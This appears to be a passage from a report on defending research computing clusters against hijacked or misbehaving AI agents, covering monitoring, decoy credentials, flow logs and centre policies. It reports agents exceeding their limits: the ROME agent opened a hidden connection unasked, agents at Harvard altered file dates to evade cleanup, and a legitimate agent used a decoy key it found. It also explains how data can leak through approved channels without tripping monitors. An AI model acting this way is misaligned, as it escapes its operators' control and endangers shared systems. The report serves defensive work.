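Forty-two actions are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*. For 42 actions, that bound is 3/42, or about 7%.

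Even a much lower rate would be a burden because agents act quickly. At Harvard's median of 3.53 commands a minute, an agent running for 24 hours would issue about 5,083 commands. The table treats each command as one action.

| False alarms per command | One agent, per day | 100 agents, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 356 | 35,600 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 508 |
| 0.001% | 1 every 20 days | 5 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a centre with 100 such agents would get about 15,000 false alarms a month, and staff would have to find any real attack among them. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* warns that an attack by agents also produces many alerts. Elastic, which sells detection software, recommends sorting the alerts with language models, as Hugging Face did in July.

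A centre could measure its own false-alarm rate by running AEGIS for a few weeks with automatic responses turned off and counting the alarms. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 harmless actions without an alarm, and one busy agent performs that many actions in 14 hours. The alarms would probably come in groups, because a profile that leaves out a necessary folder causes the same alarm every time the agent opens that folder. Correcting the profile once might then remove hundreds of alarms.

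According to Li and colleagues, violations are unambiguous because an action either fits the profile or doesn't. This avoids the errors of a system that flags behaviour that looks suspicious, but the profile can still be wrong. If the genomics analysis needs a library from project B that the profile omits, opening it raises an alarm that the researcher would call false. Adding all of project B to the profile would stop the alarm but also remove the protection against the planted text.

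The tests used profiles that suited the workflows, and did not measure how often a hurried researcher, or a language model working from her description, would write a good profile. Li and colleagues want people to review profiles where security matters most. Staff could not review profiles for the millions of jobs on a cluster like Harvard's, so most jobs would have to rely on templates.

### Leaks that break no rule

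AEGIS counts the bytes an agent sends to an approved address but does not read them. The example profile allows the agent to send 200 MB an hour to the model server, so it could send an 800 kB table of 10,000 participants 250 times an hour without a violation.

This may not matter much with a local model. With a hosted model, a hijacked agent could send its project's data to the provider or, as in the Cowork attack, to an attacker's account with the same provider, and stay within every limit. AEGIS can catch a hijacked agent that needs something outside its task, but it offers much less protection when the attacker wants the data the agent is supposed to be working on.

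*AgentSight* describes a monitor that captures both the text of an agent's messages to the model and the agent's kernel requests. An investigator could compare what the agent read with what it did next, which would help show whether a command came from the user's request or from a poisoned log. The centre would have to protect the captured prompts, as it would with a proxy that decrypts traffic.

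AEGIS also misses agents that run outside a Slurm job, because it ties each profile to a job and runs its recording program on the compute nodes. It would therefore cover agents at the Kempner Institute but not those that Aalto's users run on a login node or on their own laptops.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a detector for malicious machine-learning models that needs no profile. It looks for suspicious sequences, such as a program opening a credential file, contacting an outside address and sending data. A centre could apply the same rule to every program on the cluster, including those on login nodes. But coding agents would probably trigger it constantly, because an agent reads its saved login and contacts its provider whenever it starts. The rule would need an exception for that login but not for SSH keys.

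### Flow logs

A centre that can't add new software to its kernels can still keep flow logs. These record which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. They cover every user, whether or not they run an agent, and need no profile.

The best evidence for such basic network monitoring comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an AI agent called ROME. A standard firewall on Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network. When the violations recurred at irregular times, the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with the records of the agent's actions. The violations coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code, and nobody had asked it to take the actions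 behind them. In one case, it had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic.

An ordinary firewall thus gave the first warning, but the team needed the agent's own records to identify the cause. A centre should therefore keep both firewall and agent records, timestamped by synchronised clocks. Flow logs would also have been useful in 2020, when intruders connected from one computing centre to the next.

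Flow logs are much weaker at detecting small thefts, because research networks carry so much legitimate traffic. Many universities have a Science DMZ, a part of the network where large scientific transfers bypass the firewalls and inspection devices that would slow them down. *Benchmarking NetBASILISK* (2021) credits the US research network ESnet with introducing the idea in 2010. *Practical and Configurable Network Traffic Classification Using Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) reports that one transfer program moved 129 GB in 72 connections on the University of Utah's Science DMZ. That is an average of about 1.8 GB per connection, more than four million times the size of a private key.

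An unfamiliar destination is therefore a better warning sign than volume. The flow log will show a connection to an address that nobody at the centre has used before, but if the agent sends the key to its usual model provider, the connection will look ordinary.

### Secret scanning

Secret scanners search files, logs and code repositories for text that looks like a credential. On a cluster, they can find an exposed key before a thief does. Zheng and colleagues found exposed keys at Harvard at a rate of about six a day, few enough for staff to contact each owner and ask them to replace the key.

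A centre can also look for its data in public places. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a threat-intelligence company, reports that the company's monitoring found two public repositories that OpenAI's agents had used for storage during the July intrusion. The repositories contained 544 items, including largely intact stolen files. The agents had uploaded the items over eight and a half hours. A victim that finds such a store can learn what it has lost and which credentials to replace, but only after the data has left.

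Scanning also works better for API keys than for research data, because keys often follow a fixed format, while a table of unpublished measurements looks much like any other table. Encryption defeats scanning in both cases.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a false key or password that nobody has a reason to use, so if somebody tries it, the centre knows something is wrong. The idea is older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on making decoys more convincing, mentions fake accounts, files, database records and passwords, as well as Canarytokens, an online service that generates decoys.

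*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys on AI agents that were trying to steal records from a mock web service. In an early trial, the service had a real flaw that exposed a working key, and the decoys were placed elsewhere. The agent ignored every decoy, took the key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions under three conditions.

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
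|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Flaw fixed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Flaw fixed, decoy key put in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the flaw prevented all the thefts, which left none for the decoy to prevent, but the decoy did identify the attacking agent. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have made it look as if the decoy had provided the protection.

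The experiment used small models, and in the main test the agent was told where to look. Larger models may be harder to deceive. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise and avoid decoy systems.

In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but instead used a decoy it had found, and the system cut it off. This undermines the usual assumption that only an intruder would touch a decoy. Such mistakes would be a particular problem on a cluster, where agents search widely through directories and sometimes try to get around permission errors.

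For a cluster, the results suggest hiding the real SSH key from the agent and leaving a decoy in its usual place. The login node would refuse the decoy key and raise an alarm when anyone tried it. Reading the file should not set off the alarm, since agents read so many files. The decoy would cover a gap in AEGIS because it works however the key left the cluster. Even a thief who received the key through an approved model provider would set off the alarm by trying to log in. But a decoy gives no warning if the thief takes only research data, or tries the key only at other centres.

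### Who stops the agent

Detection is of little use if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI let its test continue after the June alert that Axios reported. OpenAI and Hugging Face have since tried to respond faster. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI plans to alert its staff within 30 minutes when problems arise, according to CyberScoop. An agent working at Harvard's median pace issues about 106 commands in 30 minutes. OpenAI says safeguards need to work at the speed of the agents, which means software has to respond before staff can.

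Ghifiardi shows that software can do this quickly. When an attacker logged in to a decoy server, the system blocked that client's next attempt to export records within 303 milliseconds, even though the client held a valid key. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement on a small test system, and a response through Slurm on a busy cluster might take longer.

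An automatic response to a false alarm can do more damage than the violation it was meant to stop. A suspended job can usually continue after someone has checked the alarm, but a job that AEGIS ends may lose days of calculation. Ghifiardi favours narrow, easily reversed responses, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes. A centre could let AEGIS suspend jobs automatically but have a person decide whether to end them.

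Revoking credentials is different, because a new SSH key takes only a few minutes to create and a stolen one may be in use within seconds. AEGIS combines the two measures in its critical response, but it would be better to separate them, so that software could revoke a key at once and only suspend the job. Revocation would still stop automated workflows that depend on the key, so the centre should revoke keys automatically only on strong evidence, such as the use of a decoy.

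An attacker could also exploit automatic responses by planting text in a shared file that leads a colleague's agent to open a forbidden folder, so that the monitor stops the colleague's work. Suspending the job limits this damage too.

A centre also needs protection that keeps working if the monitor fails. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent of one another. AEGIS and a sandbox both depend on the Linux kernel, so an intruder who gained root privileges on a node could disable both. Flow logs from separate network equipment would still record the node's connections.

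## Rules that computing centres set for agents

A centre has to decide what agents may do on its machines before it can configure a sandbox or a monitor. Many centres had published rules by autumn 2026. These centres agree that users are responsible for their agents, but differ on whether an agent may work unattended, where it may run and what it may read.

### Working unattended

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits workflows in which an agent keeps acting until it reaches a goal, without a person approving each action. The ban covers agents that edit code, run it, check the result and try again. It also covers agents that resubmit jobs or direct other agents on their own.

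The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* allows an agent to run commands that its user has reviewed and approved. The researcher whose job crashed overnight could use an agent there, but she would have to review and approve each command, including the one that submits the corrected job. Telling the agent to ask first would not be enough, because Arizona does not count safeguards that exist only in a prompt.

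Arizona's policy does more to prevent damage than disclosure. Its examples of agent actions include running commands, changing files and using the network, but not reading files. A tool that only reads code and suggests changes counts as a coding assistant, not an agent, even if it sends what it reads to a provider. Arizona forbids agents from sending restricted data unsupervised, and its general data rules still apply, but a researcher who approves every command could still expose her unpublished results.

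Other centres stop short of a ban. NCAR tells users not to let agents run commands automatically on shared systems. CHTC, the high-throughput computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wants agents to help prepare and troubleshoot jobs but not to run the scientific work themselves or operate unattended for long periods. Harvard's Kempner Institute, by contrast, explains how to run an agent unattended in a batch job, which could break the rules in Arizona. It recommends a mode in which the agent refuses any action that would need approval.

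### Fred Hutch's ban on outside connections

Fred Hutch's rules mainly concern where data goes. On its shared cluster, it prohibits any AI tool that sends prompts, data or metadata to outside servers, even for usage statistics or update checks. Researchers may run models there that make no outside connections. The ban also covers AI extensions in an editor that connects to the cluster over SSH. These extensions appear on the user's laptop but run on the cluster, and can contact their providers from there.

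These guidelines seem to conflict with agent-sandbox, whose default settings point to Fred Hutch's storage and let agents reach hosted models. Fred Hutch allows direct use of public AI services only under a "formally approved, documented exception", so sandboxing an agent that uses them is not enough. The guidelines don't mention the sandbox, so it is unclear whether its users have such an exception. A sandboxed agent would comply if its model ran on the cluster and the tool sent nothing outside.

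Fred Hutch also advises having AI tools write workflow scripts that a person reviews before running, while the sandbox's chaperon lets agents submit jobs directly. Direct submission goes against the centre's advice but may not break a rule, because the guidelines do not list it among prohibited uses.

### Rules about data and location

Many other centres accept hosted models but limit the data that users can send to them. The Kempner Institute allows only Level 1 data unless the user's school has a contract with the provider. Clemson's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* allows confidential data only with approved services under contract, and only if the sponsor's and project's rules permit it. Aalto Scientific Computing tells users never to process sensitive or confidential data through an agent and to use synthetic data instead. It has no officially approved way to use agents on its systems.

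CHPC, the University of Utah's computing centre, keeps sensitive data in a Protected Environment. CHPC's *Coding Agents*, last updated on 6 May 2026, allows external AI tools only in the separate General Environment. The centre also hosts an open model, Qwen3.6, but researchers can't yet use it with protected data because its server is in the General Environment.

Rules about where agents may run mostly aim to keep shared machines responsive. The Kempner Institute and Clemson require agents to run on compute nodes. Harvard FASRC only asks users to limit the number of agents on login nodes, so a researcher could follow its rules and still break the Kempner Institute's. Moving an agent to a compute node does little to prevent a leak if that node also has internet access. Aalto provides a separate login server for coding tools, and a centre could apply stricter network limits to such a server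 without affecting other users.

Centres also disagree about agents on a researcher's laptop. Purdue supports agents that run on the laptop and connect to the cluster over SSH. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, also permits this. But NERSC considers versions of Claude Code appropriate for its work only if they run on its supercomputer, Perlmutter.

LUMI prohibits users from giving access to agents that run on systems the user does not control. Its terms forbid sharing credentials, and it treats giving an SSH key to an online chatbot as a breach. Users also may not let such an agent run commands through a tool server they have started on LUMI. These rules protect the key, but an agent on the user's own laptop may still rely on a hosted model for its decisions.

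### The rules compared

The table covers the main rules in force in 2026. USC CARC last updated its rules on 16 July.

| Centre | Who approves actions | Where agents may run | Data | Credentials | What the centre can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | The user, for every command | Login nodes for light work, compute nodes for the rest | No unsupervised sending of restricted data | None in prompts | Staff can end suspected autonomous runs; approval depends on users |
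| Fred Hutch | A person reviews workflows first | The cluster, without outside connections | Data cleared for the cluster; review for protected data | No specific rule | No technical block described |
| Kempner Institute | The user, or preset rules | Compute nodes | Level 1, or higher under a contract | Harvard login; keys out of reach | Mostly depends on users |
| Aalto Scientific Computing | The user | The user's computer or a separate login server | Public or synthetic | Out of the agent's reach | Staff can stop disruptive agents |
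| Purdue RCAC | The user, for destructive actions | Login nodes for light work, or the user's computer | Regulated data only on approved systems | None in prompts or in files given to the agent | Staff can stop disruptive agents |
| CHTC | The user | The shared submission machine, for light work | No specific rule | Users answer for leaks | Mostly depends on users |
| NERSC | The user | Perlmutter, with only light work on login nodes | No prohibited data | None in prompts | File permissions; the rest depends on users |
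| LUMI | The user | LUMI or the user's own computer | No sensitive or confidential data | None for agents on outside systems | Staff can stop disruptive agents |
| USC CARC | The user, after an automatic check | Login and compute nodes | Users decide what to send | SSH keys blocked; other secrets need approval | Checks in supported tools, not in users' own copies |
| CHPC | The user, for every command | The General Environment | No sensitive data | No specific rule | Safeguards in the centre's own installations |

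Most centres can stop an agent that overloads a machine, but they would not notice a quiet leak of data. They rely largely on users to prevent leaks by choosing the right folder, keeping secrets away from the agent and reading each request before approving it.

Centres also give inconsistent advice on credentials. For one type of account, CHPC tells users to save an API key in a file that loads whenever they open a shell, which makes the key available to programs they start there. The Kempner Institute tells users to leave that key unset and sign in through Harvard. CHPC permits personal Claude subscriptions in its General Environment, while Harvard bars personal accounts.

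### Who answers for the agent

Under all these rules, users remain responsible for what their agents do. CHTC warns that "The agent did it" is no excuse for deleted data or exposed credentials. Harvard FASRC's rules also make users responsible for breaches of data agreements.

Holding researchers responsible gives them a reason to be careful about the choices they control, such as which extensions to install. It is less effective against prompt injection, because a researcher may follow every rule and still lose data when a colleague plants text in a log that she has good reason to trust.

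Strict liability could also discourage reporting. Arizona expects users to help staff reconstruct what an agent did, but it may restrict their access after a significant violation. A researcher who suspects a leak might stay quiet to keep her account. Aalto invites users to go through the logs with its staff if they suspect a problem. Centres that want early warnings could promise not to punish users who followed the rules and reported promptly.

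### The argument over bans

Arizona justifies its ban by arguing that agents may behave unpredictably, bypass safeguards and take actions that are hard to reconstruct. On a shared machine, they can also harm people who never chose to use an agent.

The Harvard measurements support this concern. Zheng and colleagues saw agents run computations on login nodes, put production work in a queue meant for tests, and change the dates on temporary files so that automatic cleanup would not delete them. In 3.5% of uses of one deletion command, the agent had not filled in the name of the folder to delete.

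Zheng and colleagues oppose banning agents, because a ban would forfeit their benefits and be hard to enforce when agents use the same shell as people. For example, agents can be better than people at learning from a failed job. After a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people.

Purdue's computing centre, RCAC, describes its approach as "proactive engagement, not prohibition". It observes that agents give confident but wrong answers about its clusters, such as a script for a scheduler the centre doesn't use, so it provides three tool servers that give agents accurate local information. The servers should reduce mistakes, but they do not limit what an agent can read or send.

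The two sides are partly arguing about different bans. Zheng and colleagues object to excluding agents, while Arizona excludes only unattended ones. Researchers at Arizona can still ask an agent to explain a crash and correct a script, but they can't leave it testing corrections overnight.

Even this narrower ban is difficult to enforce, because staff can't see whether a user approved a command. A series of resubmitted jobs might come from an agent or from an ordinary script. Arizona allows staff to stop activity that looks autonomous before they know what the user intended, so they might sometimes stop legitimate work. The rule is still useful because careful users can learn from it what to avoid, and staff have clear authority to act.

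The rules' reliance on user approval is a more serious weakness. Agents at Harvard issued commands too fast for a user to review each one, and NERSC cautions that users who face too many routine requests stop treating them as warnings. A user could then approve every command without really supervising the agent.

A ban on unattended agents is a reasonable temporary measure for a centre that is mainly worried about damage or overload and has no way to confine agents. It protects much less against exfiltration, because a user who approves a single command in a hurry can expose a key. For agents that run without approval requests, NERSC suggests a container with no network access and read-only access to shared data. This setup would protect confidentiality better than asking a tired researcher to approve every command.

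### A separate identity for the agent

A centre could also admit agents but identify them separately from their users. NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and access rights, all tied to the person or system operating it. It warns that an agent running under a user's local account can impersonate her and use all her access. This also undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who performed an action. Agents on research clusters normally run under a user's account.

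Existing standards could provide much of what such a system needs. In the debugging session, the cluster might first verify the agent program and give it a temporary cryptographic identity, using a standard called SPIFFE. The researcher would then delegate limited rights to it, such as reading project A and submitting one test job. OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to let one service access another for a user, can express these rights in a token. An extension called DPoP ties the token to a key that the agent holds, so someone who found only the token in a log could not use it. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to keep those limits in place when one agent passes work to another.

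Centres would still need to connect these tokens to their clusters' own controls. File permissions and Slurm work with local accounts, so a token for project A does not stop an agent from opening project B's files. The centre would have to run the agent under a separate account with access only to project A, or use a sandbox or broker that enforces the token's limits.

NIST's work on a practical guide is at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a demonstration project and invited comments from 5 February to 2 April. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, and logs to link each action to both the agent that took it and the agent's user. The project would begin with organisations that control their own agents. Its examples cover office work, security and software development,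 but don't include research clusters.

The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for 10 November. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback before it drafts a project description, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). Computing centres that need separate identities for agents soon will therefore have to design their own arrangements.

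### What would change in an investigation

Suppose text in project A's log leads an agent to copy data from project B. If the agent had an identity separate from the researcher's, the audit log would name the agent rather than the researcher and show that its session was authorised only for project A. If the agent's account also had no access to project B, the attempt would fail and the audit log could record the refusal.

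Investigators could then search for everything else the agent had opened and every job it had submitted. They could revoke its credentials without stopping the researcher's other jobs. The records would also support her account if she said she had not issued the command herself. She might still be responsible for the agent, but the centre could more easily tell a hijacked agent from deliberate theft.

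Purdue routinely archives the contents of job scripts, which could show what an agent had tried to run. But if an agent wrote a key into a script, the archive would also contain the key, so investigators would need to protect the archive and replace the key.

Explaining why the agent had opened project B would take more than a separate identity. Booth and colleagues also want to track where an agent's prompts and data come from, and they ask how agents could record their intent in a form that nobody can secretly alter. Such records could help link the planted text to the agent's later actions.

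These measures don't work if the researcher runs an unregistered agent under her own account. NIST expects people to keep sharing credentials with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one. A centre could allow unattended runs only under an agent's own restricted identity. A researcher who wanted her agent to keep testing corrections overnight would then have a good reason to register it.
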